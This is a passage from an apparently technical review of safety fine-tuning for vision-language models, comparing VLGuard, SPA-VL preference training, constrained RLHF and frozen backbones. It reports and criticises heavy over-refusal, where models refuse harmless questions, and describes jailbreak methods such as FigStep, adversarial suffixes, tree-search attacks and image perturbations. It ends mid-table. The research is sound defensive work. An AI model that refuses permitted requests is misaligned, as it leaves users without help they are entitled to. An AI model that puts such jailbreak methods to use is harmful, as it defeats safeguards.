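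This last result is weaker when Llama-Guard does the scoring. Under both Llama-Guard and phrase matching, the FigStep ASR fell to zero and the suffix attack worked about 12% to 13% of the time. On XSTest's unsafe questions, however, Llama-Guard scored the original 7B model at 11.0% and the mixed one at 8.0%, a difference of six questions. It must have flagged at least eight replies that contained a refusal phrase, either by mistake or because the model apologised and then gave harmful content anyway.

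Visual accuracy changed very little. The appendix gives scores for the 7B post-hoc model only in its LoRA version.

| Model | ScienceQA | VizWiz |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B, original | 67.68% | 55.16% |
| LLaVA-7B, post-hoc with LoRA | 67.92% | 57.76% |
| LLaVA-7B, mixed | 68.47% | 56.78% |
| LLaVA-13B, original | 71.64% | 57.50% |
| LLaVA-13B, post-hoc | 70.80% | 57.55% |
| LLaVA-13B, mixed | 71.54% | 59.11% |
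| MiniGPT-v2, original | 57.06% | 53.60% |
| MiniGPT-v2, post-hoc | 57.56% | 54.71% |
| MiniGPT-v2, mixed | 59.44% | 54.23% |

The largest fall is 0.84 points, for the 13B post-hoc model on ScienceQA. Zong and colleagues suggest that the safety data may even improve helpfulness, but the gains are too small to be more than weak evidence. When they retrained the 7B model after deleting 247 harmful samples and adding nothing, its VizWiz score rose by 1.1 points, so the 1.6-point gain in the mixed run could easily come from retraining.

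Replies to harmless requests about images also did not get worse in the Safe-Safe comparison. The 7B model won 18.8% of comparisons with GPT-4V before safety training, 19.0% after the post-hoc run and 20.8% after the mixed run.

Three human evaluators, who did not know which model wrote each reply, also compared answers from before and after safety training on 30 samples from each test subset. They preferred the safety-trained LLaVA models in 90% to 100% of the harmful cases. On harmless requests, the safety-trained models won between 42% and 55% of comparisons, and the team concluded that quality had not suffered. With 30 samples, though, the margin of error is about 18 points either way, so the 13B mixed model's 42% could reflect no change or a noticeable loss.

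### Ordinary data alongside the refusals

The 5,000 ordinary examples in the post-hoc recipe are essential. The heavy over-refusal described earlier came from training the 7B model on VLGuard alone, which left it answering only 41.6% of XSTest's safe questions and none of the unsafe ones. With the ordinary examples the figures were 80.8% and 6.0%. (The paper describes these as LoRA runs, but the safety figures with ordinary data match its full fine-tuning run and the utility figure matches its LoRA run, so the row probably combines two models.)

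VLGuard has about 1,000 ordinary answers of its own, but they were evidently not enough. In the team's other comparison, adding 5,000 text-only examples from Alpaca, a set of general instructions, raised the share of safe questions answered to 81.1%. The LLaVA examples, most of which have images, did almost exactly as well. This suggests that the model didn't need harmless text questions in particular, even though all of VLGuard's examples have images and XSTest has none. The proportion of refusals in the training data may matter more. It was two-thirds with VLGuard alone and a quarter in the full mixture.

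The form of the ordinary examples did matter on a newer model. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B to refuse harmful requests to point at something in a picture, such as the best spot in a room for taking drugs unseen. Their training mixtures had 120 to 300 refusals, at least 1,400 harmless examples and another 1,548 examples of ordinary pointing. The trained model refused 24.7% of the harmless requests in MOSSBench, a test of over-refusal with images, up from 15.3% before training.

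The team then trained the model without parts of the mixture. Without the harmless requests that resembled the harmful ones, the model refused every harmless pointing request in a test of social bias. When the team removed ordinary questions from the safety data, leaving only harmful and harmless pointing requests, refusals on MOSSBench rose to 55%. Training on one kind of harmless request therefore did little to prevent refusals of another kind.

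In two further experiments, Zong and colleagues kept the ordinary data constant and instead varied the number of safety samples from 100 to 2,000. A small number was enough to protect against plain harmful requests, while resistance to the suffix attack kept improving as they added more. The model still answered most harmless questions.

They also trained a model on 500 safety images, excluding everything related to privacy. The model still refused every privacy-related request in the Unsafe subset. The team interprets this as generalisation to a kind of harm absent from its safety training. That may be right, but the privacy images came from the same collections as the others, and a model that had become quicker to refuse unusual pictures would have achieved the same score. Wang and colleagues later argued that the refusals need not concern harmful subjects.

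### Stronger attacks

FigStep and the suffix are fixed attacks. The team also tried an adaptive one, Tree of Attacks with Pruning, in which a second language model keeps rewriting a harmful request and drops the less promising versions. It succeeded against the original 7B model 62% of the time, against the post-hoc model 34% and against the mixed model 20%. The team limited the search to three rounds to save computing time, so a more persistent attacker would probably do better. Chen and colleagues later got past this kind of training with much smaller changes in wording.

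An attacker who has the model's weights can also calculate small changes to an image that push the model towards harmful text. Under this attack, the safety-trained models were still somewhat less toxic than the original model, but they lost most of their advantage and produced toxic text about as often as the original did without an attack. Zong and colleagues expected this and present VLGuard as a first layer of safety against people who can only send requests to the model.

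### Testing the claim of "almost no cost"

The claim is plainly true for computing time, and it also holds for accuracy on ScienceQA and VizWiz. The increase in over-refusal on XSTest is harder to call negligible. The 7B model refused 22 of the 250 harmless questions before safety training and 44 to 48 after full fine-tuning. That is still fewer than the 65 Vicuna refused, but a LLaVA user would notice twice as many pointless refusals as before.

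XSTest has no images, so over-refusal had hardly been tested on prompts with images, where it is most likely. In *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2025) trained one older model and two newer ones on VLGuard. They tested the models on three general benchmarks, MMStar (single images), MMMU (some questions with several images) and a multi-image part of MMT-Bench. They also used MSSBench, which pairs an instruction with one image that makes it harmless and another that makes it dangerous. The table gives the percentage of correct or appropriate answers before and after training on VLGuard.

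| Model and method | MMStar | MMMU | MMT-Bench, several images | MSSBench, harmless situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, mixed | 34.13 → 31.73 | 36.44 → 33.22 | 50.46 → 37.35 | 99.67 → 97.67 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, post-hoc | 34.13 → 31.06 | 36.44 → 33.00 | 50.46 → 44.96 | 99.67 → 95.33 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, post-hoc | 58.53 → 51.47 | 51.00 → 41.56 | 62.90 → 45.79 | 99.23 → 64.37 |
| InternVL2.5-8B, post-hoc | 62.87 → 61.73 | 54.33 → 52.67 | 60.70 → 58.68 | 99.67 → 63.33 |

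Every score fell. Most of the failed answers began with "I'm sorry", so the models were refusing to answer rather than losing the ability to read images. Qwen2-VL refused harmless instructions 18% of the time when they were given alone and 42% of the time when a blank white picture was added. The two newer models responded safely in about 60% of MSSBench's dangerous situations, up from under 5%, but much of that gain came from refusing more requests of every kind.

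Part of the gap between the two papers may come from differences in the training data. Ding and colleagues report that general examples made up 33% of their VLGuard training data, the same share as in VLGuard alone. Adding the 5,000 extra examples from the original post-hoc recipe would raise that share to 75%. If they left those examples out, their post-hoc results should be compared with the original run on VLGuard alone, which also produced heavy over-refusal. This doesn't explain why the mixed LLaVA model, which was trained on all the general data, still lost 13 points on questions with several images. But LLaVA-1.5 learned from single images, so its ability to handle several was probably fragile already.

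Missing ordinary data can't fully explain the loss of helpfulness in newer models either. *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports a test of the full recipe, with 3,000 VLGuard examples and 5,000 from LLaVA-1.5's training set. LLaVA-1.5-7B kept its helpfulness, while InternVL2-8B became over-defensive and noticeably less helpful. The paper attributes LLaVA's result to the match with its original training data. The same 5,000 examples were new to InternVL2 and may have been worse than the data it was originally trained on.

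The most extreme figure is second-hand. Shayegani and colleagues cite work by Rong and colleagues in which Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking refused 21% of harmless MOSSBench requests before VLGuard training and 95% after it. A model that refuses this many harmless requests would be of little use to most people, even if its ASR were low.

"Almost no cost" is therefore a fair description of the original paper's results for LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-v2, apart from the extra refusals on XSTest, but it has been a poor prediction for other models. It is safer to measure over-refusal with images each time, and to take the ordinary examples from the model's own training data where possible.

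### Public training data and developers' practice

Mixed fine-tuning requires the original training data. Ding and colleagues could try it on LLaVA but had to use the post-hoc method for Qwen2-VL and InternVL2.5, whose training data they could not access. This is one reason so much of the evidence concerns LLaVA-1.5, which Liu and colleagues built from public datasets so that others could reproduce it. For the same reason, *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (2026) still used LLaVA-1.5 for retraining experiments, along with a newer open model, LLaVA-OneVision-1.5.

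*LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025) describes 22 million instruction examples in categories such as captions, charts, mathematics and science, but no safety category. VLGuard's 2,000 images would make up less than 0.01% of that data, and matching the 0.3% share in LLaVA-1.5 would take about 66,000. It isn't clear that the share is what matters, because Zong and colleagues varied the amount of safety data only in the post-hoc setting, where even a few hundred examples are a noticeable fraction of the training data.

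Shayegani and colleagues propose a workaround for models whose training data is private. They gave the model harmless requests before training it, kept the replies that answered correctly, and used those as the ordinary examples. The model was therefore trained on its own existing behaviour rather than another model's.

Microsoft included safety data in the training of its own open-weight Phi models. According to the *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024), Phi-3.5-Vision received safety data, both text-only and with images, in supervised training and again in preference training, and this improved its results on three safety benchmarks, including VLGuard. Microsoft tested on VLGuard again in the *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025).

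A year later, Microsoft was using VLGuard as training data. Aneja, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B Technical Report*, describe three training stages: 2 million examples for the projector, 62.8 million for single-image instruction tuning, and 3.2 million for long documents, multiple images and safety. They list VLGuard in the third stage alongside three other safety datasets, which also appear in the second. This approach falls between mixed and post-hoc fine-tuning, because safety data is mixed into the main training and used again in a smaller final stage with a much lower learning rate. If Microsoft used each of VLGuard's 3,000 pairs once, they would make up about 0.1% of that final stage.

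In Microsoft's automated safety tests, the finished model had a defect rate of 1.4% on text and 4.5% on requests with images. Aneja and colleagues give no figures for over-refusal or for a version trained without the safety data, so VLGuard's effects on safety and over-refusal are unknown.

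## Mixed training, sequential training and preference training compared

Zong and colleagues got similar results whether they added VLGuard to the visual instruction data or trained on it afterwards. Lee and colleagues made a similar comparison but got two very different models. One refused harmful requests with images but still answered many harmful text requests, while the other refused almost everything harmful but also most of XSTest's harmless questions. Lee and colleagues also tried preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse replies. The resulting model fell between the other two on harmful text and over-refusal, but protected less well against harmful images than either.

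### VLGuard during or after visual training

Lee and colleagues used LLaMA-2-Chat 7B and the filtered LLaVA data described earlier. For the mixed model, they added VLGuard to the second training stage. For the sequential model, they completed the visual training and then trained on VLGuard alone. The text ASR below combines SorryBench and WildJailbreak. The image ASR combines MM-SafetyBench, FigStep and SIUO, a smaller test in which an innocent-looking message becomes dangerous when read with its picture. In one example, a user admires the scenery in a photograph of a railway and wants to lie down on the tracks.

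| LLaMA-2-Chat 7B | Text ASR | Image ASR | SIUO ASR | XSTest over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone, no visual training | 10.4% | – | – | 68.0% |
| Visual training only | 54.4% | 96.2% | 96.0% | 19.6% |
| Mixed | 44.8% | 3.1% | 39.5% | 21.2% |
| Sequential | 0.7% | 0.7% | 7.2% | 73.2% |

The mixed model has an image ASR of 3.1%, but it gave unsafe replies to 39.5% of SIUO's requests. It answered almost none of the requests in MM-SafetyBench and FigStep, and SIUO has so few requests that it barely affects the average. If the three tests counted equally, the mixed model's image ASR would be 13.3%.

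Mixed training helped much less on text. The ASR fell from 26.2% to 15.8% on SorryBench's plain requests and from 58.1% to 48.6% on WildJailbreak's disguised ones. One possible reason is that all of VLGuard's refusals come with an image, while the text-only conversations in LLaVA's data nearly always comply. A model trained on both could learn to refuse mainly when a prompt includes an image. The sequential run had no text-only conversations to stop the refusals from spreading to text. Lee and colleagues did not test this explanation, which they could have done by adding some text-only refusals to the mixture.

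Zong and colleagues' mixed model did learn to refuse harmful text when they scored its responses by refusal phrases, but they measured much less improvement with Llama-Guard. Lee and colleagues used a later version of Llama-Guard, so the scoring may explain part of the disagreement.

The mixed and sequential models differ in their proportion of ordinary data as well as in timing. The mixed data had more than 300 ordinary examples for every refusal, while VLGuard alone has one for every two refusals and Zong and colleagues' post-hoc recipe has about three for every refusal. Lee and colleagues' sequential model therefore shows the effect of safety training that comes last and includes little ordinary data, but not that safety training must cause heavy over-refusal whenever it comes last.

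The two papers also disagree about how often the backbone initially refused XSTest's harmless questions. Lee and colleagues report a refusal rate of 68.0%, whereas Zong and colleagues report that it answered 68.4% of them, which implies a refusal rate of only 31.6%. To identify refusals, Zong and colleagues matched phrases, while Lee and colleagues describe keyword matching in their main text and a check by GPT-4 in their appendix. The published figures don't show which result is right. The sequential model's refusal rate of 73.2% is close to the backbone's if Lee and colleagues are right, but more than double it if Zong and colleagues are. Its rise from 19.6% to 73.2% during safety training doesn't depend on the backbone's score.

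### The collapse on one visual benchmark

Lee and colleagues measured utility with three tests. MMBench and SEEDBench have four-way multiple-choice questions, and MME has questions with two possible answers.

| LLaMA-2-Chat 7B | MMBench | MME | SEEDBench | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual training only | 65.3% | 61.2% | 67.1% | 64.3% |
| Mixed | 66.1% | 61.2% | 66.2% | 64.1% |
| Sequential | 60.1% | 2.01% | 64.3% | 42.3% |

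Mixed training barely reduced performance here. The sequential model's average score fell by 22 points, and nearly 90% of that drop came from MME. The model lost a modest but noticeable 5.2 and 2.8 points on the other two tests.

Lee and colleagues suggest that the model may have lost knowledge from its visual training. Forgetting can't easily explain a score of 2.01% on MME, because a model that knew nothing about the pictures could still get about half the questions right by guessing. A score so far below chance suggests that most replies did not contain either answer in a form the scorer could match. The appendix describes the scoring as an exact match on answers extracted from the replies, but does not explain the low score.

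Refusals are a likely cause. In the appendix's sample replies, the sequential model declines to explain how a mountain beside a beach might have formed. It also refuses to describe how to blow up a balloon, on the grounds that the image shows a dangerous object. That question comes from XSTest and has no image, so the model was repeating the form of VLGuard's refusals where it didn't apply. The mixed model answered both questions. Ding and colleagues found that most of the failed answers after VLGuard training began with an apology. A count of refusals on MME would test this explanation, but Lee and colleagues don't give one.

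If refusals did cause the collapse, the model may have kept most of its ability to interpret images, and getting it to answer again could take much less training than rebuilding that ability would. Until then, the model would be just as unhelpful to users as if it had lost the ability.

### Direct preference optimization

Supervised safety training gives the model one reply to imitate, usually a refusal. Preference training gives it two replies to the same request and teaches it to favour the better one. The better reply can be a refusal, a warning with some safe advice, or a full answer to a harmless question.

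In the older form of preference training, developers first train a reward model to score replies, then use reinforcement learning to make the language model produce replies with high scores. For a request $x$ (here an image with a question) and a reply $y$, the objective is

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $\pi_\theta$ gives the probabilities of the model being trained, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives those of a frozen copy made before training. The second term penalises the model for moving away from the copy, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

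*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, which needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, the method starts from the known solution to the objective above:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The factor $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

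$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

A standard model of preferences sets the probability that people prefer reply $y_w$ to reply $y_l$ at $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$. The $Z(x)$ terms cancel in the subtraction because both replies answer the same request. What remains contains only probabilities that the two copies of the model can supply, which gives the DPO loss:

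$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

At the start the two copies are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of the better reply by 5 and lowers that of the worse one by 15. The difference is 20, multiplying by $\beta$ gives 2, and the loss drops to 0.13. The loss would be the same if the log-probability of the better reply fell by 5 and that of the worse one by 25, because only the difference counts. DPO can therefore teach a model to avoid a harmful reply without making it more likely to write the better reply in the data.

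### The SPA-VL dataset

DPO needs pairs of replies, but VLGuard has only single answers. To supply such pairs, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) built *SPA-VL*, a much larger dataset with 93,258 training examples on about 32,000 images. Each example has an image, a question, a chosen reply and a rejected one.

The team searched a public image collection with keywords for 53 kinds of harm. Google's Gemini wrote a simple question about each image. Using a jailbreak prompt, the team also had Gemini rewrite it as a harder question and as a statement meant to draw out a harmful reply. Twelve models answered, including a jailbroken version of Gemini that supplied some deliberately bad replies. For each question, the team drew two replies from models with different safety records and asked GPT-4V to choose the more harmless one, or the more helpful one if they were equally harmless. GPT-4V judged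 each pair twice with the order swapped, and the team discarded ties and inconsistent choices.

The classifier MD-Judge flagged about half the questions as unsafe, so the data also includes many harmless ones. It flagged 42.2% of the rejected replies and 11.7% of the chosen ones. More than one in ten of the replies the model learns to favour may therefore be harmful, though GPT-4V preferred them to the alternatives.

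The ASR was much lower when the training pairs included both good and bad replies. Zhang and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on about 10,000 pairs drawn from different groups of models and tested it on AdvBench with the "Absolutely, here's" suffix. The ASR was 65.4% with replies from only the three safest models, 60.8% with replies from only the five least safe, and 6.5% with replies from all twelve. They interpret this to mean that a model needs examples of both what to do and what to avoid.

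### Zhang and colleagues' results with LLaVA

Zhang and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with DPO and also with PPO, a reinforcement learning method that uses a separate reward model. Their HarmEval set contains 265 harmful questions.

| LLaVA-1.5-7B | MM-SafetyBench ASR | AdvBench ASR | AdvBench ASR with suffix | HarmEval ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.5% | 98.1% | 99.8% | 44.2% |
| DPO, 30,000 pairs | 0.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
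| PPO, 90,000 pairs | 0.5% | 0.2% | 2.1% | 0% |

The team picked these models as the best of each type by their scores on these same tests, but the improvement is too large for selection to explain. The MM-SafetyBench ASR also fell for two other models, from 14.3% to 1.6% for Qwen-VL-Chat and from 16.2% to 1.0% for InternLM-XComposer.

The table's scores for the original LLaVA, however, are very different from other teams' results. On plain AdvBench requests, the table gives an ASR of 98.1%, while Zong and colleagues measured 6.45% for the same model. On MM-SafetyBench, the table's figure is the lower one, at 20.5% compared with about 97% in Lee and colleagues' image average. The drops within the table are informative, but its absolute figures can't be compared with those from other papers.

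DPO needed far more examples than VLGuard training, where a few hundred images were enough to stop plain harmful requests. With 1,000 pairs, the MM-SafetyBench ASR fell only from 20.5% to 18.8%, and AdvBench requests still succeeded 91.5% of the time. With 5,000 pairs, these rates were 4.5% and 10.0%. One reason may be that DPO's learning rate was one-twentieth of the rate Lee and colleagues used for visual training. Another may be that many SPA-VL pairs don't contrast a refusal with a harmful answer.

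Training the projector as well as the backbone helped with harmful images. On the MM-SafetyBench version that combines generated pictures with written words, the ASR was 1.2% when the team trained the projector and 5.4% when they froze it. On AdvBench, which has no images, freezing it made almost no difference. LoRA also gave the 7B model weaker protection than full fine-tuning. With LoRA, the ASR was 9.8% on MM-SafetyBench and 14.0% on HarmEval, although both methods reduced the AdvBench ASR to zero.

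Zhang and colleagues say general ability was not significantly reduced, which fits most of their tests. After DPO on 30,000 pairs, MMBench fell from 64.8% to 63.4%, VQAv2 fell from 76.7% to 74.4%, and VizWiz rose from 54.0% to 57.0%. The exception is POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the picture, where the score fell from 85.9 to 78.6. PPO lowered the POPE score less, to 82.8.

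Their helpfulness tests compare replies and don't isolate over-refusal, but one of their examples suggests it was a problem. A user asks which illegal drugs are most likely to cause lasting physical and psychological harm. The original LLaVA names heroin, cocaine and methamphetamine and lists some health effects. The DPO model declines to discuss illegal drugs or their consequences, and the PPO model offers general advice about healthy living without answering. The paper presents these changes as a reduction in harm, but the question could easily come from a worried parent, and the original answer contains ordinary health information.

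### Preference training on Tulu-2

Lee and colleagues tested SPA-VL on a different backbone and measured over-refusal directly. They used Tulu-2 7B, which has the same architecture as LLaMA-2-Chat but had received only supervised training. LLaMA-2-Chat had already been through preference training, which would have made the effect of further preference training hard to isolate. After visual training, they applied DPO with either SPA-VL or SafeRLHF, a text-only set of safety preferences.

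| Tulu-2 7B | Text ASR | Image ASR | XSTest over-refusal | MMBench | MME | SEEDBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual training only | 64.7% | 95.4% | 14.4% | 66.3% | 63.2% | 66.1% |
| With SafeRLHF | 40.9% | 90.8% | 18.8% | 66.5% | 63.0% | 65.3% |
| With SPA-VL | 19.5% | 14.0% | 42.0% | 65.3% | 50.2% | 66.4% |

The text-only preferences gave some protection against harmful text and almost none against harmful images, with little downside. SPA-VL did better on both, so preferences about images carried over to text better than the reverse. It also cut the SIUO ASR from 91.0% to 7.8%, but the model refused nearly three times as many of XSTest's harmless questions as before.

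Most of the utility loss was again on one test. MME fell by 13 points, while MMBench fell by only one and SEEDBench rose slightly. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the largest fall was on POPE, which, like MME, asks yes-or-no questions. SPA-VL may make models less likely to give a bare yes or no, perhaps because its chosen replies are long and cautious. This is only a guess, since neither team sorted the failed answers into refusals, unclear replies and mistakes.

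Lee and colleagues conclude that preference training harms visual skills less than supervised safety training but gives weaker protection. Their main experiments can't fully support this, because they applied the two methods to different backbones. A repeat with Vicuna 7B as the backbone for both methods removes that difference.

| Vicuna 7B | Text ASR | Image ASR | XSTest over-refusal | Average utility |
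|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual training only | 58.7% | 97.3% | 25.3% | 61.1% |
| Mixed with VLGuard | 51.1% | 8.0% | 27.8% | 60.9% |
| VLGuard afterwards | 1.0% | 1.1% | 92.8% | 39.9% |
| DPO with SafeRLHF | 47.7% | 89.9% | 29.5% | 59.2% |
| DPO with SPA-VL | 33.9% | 21.3% | 57.0% | 57.2% |

The pattern is the same, with even more over-refusal. The sequential model refused 92.8% of the harmless questions, whereas Zong and colleagues got 58.4% when they trained a LLaVA model of the same size on VLGuard alone. Mixed training did better than SPA-VL on images, over-refusal and utility, and worse only on text. So the conclusion about visual skills holds only in comparison with sequential training. The methods also still use different data, and SPA-VL has about thirty times as many examples as VLGuard. Training one model by DPO on SPA-VL and another to imitate only the chosen replies in SPA-VL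 could separate the effect of the training method from that of the data.

### Whether safety and visual training conflict

Lee and colleagues explain their results by arguing that visual training and safety training pull a model in different directions. On this view, training on both at once produces a compromise, and training on one after the other makes the model lose some of what it learned first.

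To test the idea, they further trained two copies of the visually trained LLaMA-2 model, one on VLGuard (the sequential model) and the other on 46,000 conversations about images. They then gave harmful text requests to the original and both copies and compared their hidden states, the vectors that each layer passes to the next. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The hidden states of the copy trained on conversations stayed close to the original's in every layer. Those of the VLGuard copy differed more, especially in the upper layers, where the similarity fell to nearly 0.7.

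This result shows that VLGuard changed the model's processing of harmful requests more than extra conversation data did, but it is weaker evidence of a conflict. The original model answered most harmful requests, and so presumably did the copy trained on conversations, while the VLGuard copy refused them. The upper layers largely determine the next word, so a model that starts its reply with an apology should have different hidden states there. The measurement also gives only each copy's distance from the original, so it doesn't show whether the two copies moved in opposite directions.

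The team used only harmful text requests for this comparison. Hidden states on harmless questions about images would be more informative, because a true conflict should also disturb how the model processes those questions. Another direct test would be to check whether a training step on VLGuard increases the loss on ordinary visual examples.

The scores suggest at most a partial conflict. The mixed model kept its visual accuracy and refused nearly all the requests on MM-SafetyBench and FigStep, so one set of weights can do both. Lee and colleagues' remedy of averaging the weights of the two copies would also be unlikely to work if the copies' changes cancelled each other out. The mixed model's remaining weakness on text could come from competing objectives, but the lack of text-only refusals in VLGuard would explain it just as well.

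### Safety as a constraint on helpfulness

SPA-VL combines harmlessness and helpfulness in a single choice between two replies. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Safe RLHF-V*, keep them apart. Their dataset, BeaverTails-V, records which of two replies is more helpful and, separately, which is safer. The safety scale gives a plain refusal a lower score than one that adds warnings and guidance. The team trained a reward model $R$ on the first set of judgements and a cost model $C$ on the second, then set the objective

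$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}[R(y,x)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(y,x) \leq 0.$$

In practice, the training subtracts the average cost from the average reward after multiplying it by a weight $\lambda$. The weight changes during training:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \text{proj}_{[0,\,\nu_{\max}]}\left[\lambda + \alpha\,(J_C - b)\right].$$

Here $J_C$ is the average cost, $b$ is the permitted level and $\alpha$ is the step size. While replies are too harmful, $\lambda$ grows and training puts more weight on safety. Once they are safe enough, $\lambda$ shrinks and training puts more weight on helpfulness. The projection keeps $\lambda$ between zero and a maximum, $\nu_{\max}$, because the model sometimes collapsed when $\lambda$ could grow without limit. In the team's run, $\lambda$ quickly reached the maximum, later rose and fell with the cost, and finally declined to zero.

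By contrast, a mixture of refusals and ordinary examples fixes the balance before training begins. Ji and colleagues tried fixed weights on Qwen2-VL-7B and found that the results depended heavily on the value, and that some values made the model produce gibberish. With the adjustable weight, the model reached win rates of about 70% for both safety and helpfulness from every starting value they tried.

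The cost model was harder to train than the reward model. With 5,000 pairs, the reward model matched the helpfulness judgements 82.2% of the time, but the cost model matched the safety judgements only 54.5% of the time, barely better than chance. The cost model needed about 15,000 pairs to reach 79%.

Ji and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare each trained model's replies with the original model's, and they report the results as win rates, where 0.5 means no change. On VLGuard, LLaVA-1.5-7B trained with their constrained method scored 0.852 for safety and 0.793 for helpfulness, and it scored above 0.5 on both measures in all five of their tests. A model they trained by DPO on the safety judgements alone scored higher on safety in every test, with 0.910 on VLGuard. The constrained method thus gave up some safety for a gain in helpfulness. It is hard to tell from win rates how safe the model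 is, because the original LLaVA answers most harmful requests, and a model can win most comparisons with it while still answering many of them.

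## Freezing, constraining and merging the language backbone

Training on safety data teaches a model what to refuse, but visual training can still change every weight that the backbone's earlier refusals depend on. Developers can limit these changes directly by freezing all or part of the backbone, restricting the directions in which its weights move, or training freely and then averaging the resulting weights with those of a safer model. Freezing and constraints can only preserve refusals the backbone already learned from text. Averaging can also bring in refusals from another model, and the one team that tested both averaging and freezing found that averaging protected far better against harmful image requests.

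### A fully frozen backbone

Training only the projector leaves the backbone's weights unchanged, so the finished model refuses the same text-only requests as before, provided the system prompt and generation settings also stay the same.

An image changes the input. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, write the probability of an answer $a$ to an image $x$ and a question $q$ as

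$$p(a \mid x, q) = f_\psi\left(a \mid [Z;\ \text{emb}(q)]\right), \qquad Z = P_\theta(E_\phi(x)).$$

Here $f_\psi$ is the backbone with weights $\psi$, and $\text{emb}(q)$ is the question's sequence of word embeddings. The team trains only the projector $P_\theta$ and keeps the encoder $E_\phi$ and the backbone fixed. The vectors in $Z$ need not resemble any word embedding, so the backbone's safety training never covered them. In the 743-billion-parameter GLM-5.2, the average image vector was almost at right angles to the average text vector at the input (cosine similarity 0.02). The similarity rose to 0.46 by layer 12 and 0.91 by layer 77, near the end of the network.

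The projector may also learn to discourage refusals. Its training adjusts $\theta$ until the frozen backbone produces the answers in the dataset. If all of those answers comply with the request, the image vectors can come to carry a general cue to comply along with the content of the picture. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues found that a projector with only about 50 million parameters suppressed frozen models' reasoning before they answered, after training on answers that all began with an empty reasoning block. The team needed a round of reinforcement learning, again on the projector alone, to restore the reasoning. They did not test harmful requests, but a projector could plausibly suppress refusals in the same way.

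The reinforcement learning used 16,384 mathematics problems presented as images, with a text prompt that only asked the model to solve the problem in the image. FigStep also puts its harmful requests in images. Projector training can therefore teach a model with a frozen backbone to follow instructions written in an image without teaching it to refuse harmful ones.

### The cost to visual performance

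According to Lee and colleagues, developers of early vision-language models froze the language model to retain its language skills but had trouble reaching good visual performance, and later developers unfroze it. Two early models, BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4, scored 34.0% and 27.6% on MMMU, a test of college-level questions about images.

A much larger backbone raises such scores, though partly because it can answer more of the questions without the images. With its projector, GLM-5.2 scored 71.4% on MMMU, and 63.6% with the images removed. On BLINK, which tests perception more directly, it scored 50.9% on single-image tasks, where guessing gives 41.9%, and 39.6% on multi-image tasks, where guessing gives 37.1%. Nearly half of its replies to the multi-image questions contained no answer the scorer could read. The projector was trained only on single images, so freezing may not be the main reason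 for that failure.

Some of the other weaknesses also came from the projector's training. With 1,000 training examples of matching points between pictures, the team raised GLM-5.2's BLINK score on that task from 26.2% to 56.4% without changing the backbone. They didn't compare it with a version whose backbone was also trained on images, so their results don't measure exactly how much freezing lowers performance.

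Some developers keep the language model unchanged and add trainable parts around it. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes adding cross-attention layers, which let the language model draw on image features, after every fourth self-attention layer. In the 405-billion-parameter model, the new layers have about 100 billion parameters. Meta also kept training the image encoder because this improved performance, especially at reading text in pictures. The *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* describes this design as preserving the core language model but scoring lower on visual benchmarks than full fine-tuning.

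For Phi-4-Multimodal, Microsoft instead froze the 3.8-billion-parameter language model and trained a 370-million-parameter LoRA module on all its linear layers for use with images. According to the report, the model performs about as well on visual benchmarks as fully fine-tuned models and keeps its original performance on text. The guarantee for text holds only while the vision module is inactive. When a request includes an image, the backbone runs with the modified weights $M'$ described earlier, which could have lost any of its refusals. Attaching a blank picture to a harmful text request might be enough to switch the model to these weights.

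Phi-4-Multimodal's safety results can't show whether freezing helped, because Microsoft included safety examples in the vision training data. Comparing the model's responses to the same harmful text with and without the vision module would be more informative.

### Freezing the safety layers

If refusals depend mainly on a few layers, developers could freeze those and train the rest. In earlier work on text models, Li, Yao and colleagues identified "safety layers" that are important for recognising and declining malicious requests, and proposed freezing them during fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues tested this on LLaMA-2-Chat 7B, using the safety layers identified in that work, layers 6 to 14 (of 32, numbered from 0).

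To see how visual training changed the layers, Lee and colleagues first gave harmful questions to the backbone and the visually trained model, and compared the hidden states at the last position in each layer. The cosine similarity was close to 1 in the earliest layers, about 0.5 in the safety layers and about 0.2 in the deepest ones. They interpret this as a substantial change in the safety layers. But each layer's hidden state also reflects changes in all the layers before it, so a falling similarity doesn't show which weights changed most. It also doesn't show which changes affected refusals.

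Freezing different groups of layers is a better test because the team changed only which layers were frozen and kept the training data and loss the same.

| Frozen layers | Text ASR | Image ASR | XSTest over-refusal | Average utility |
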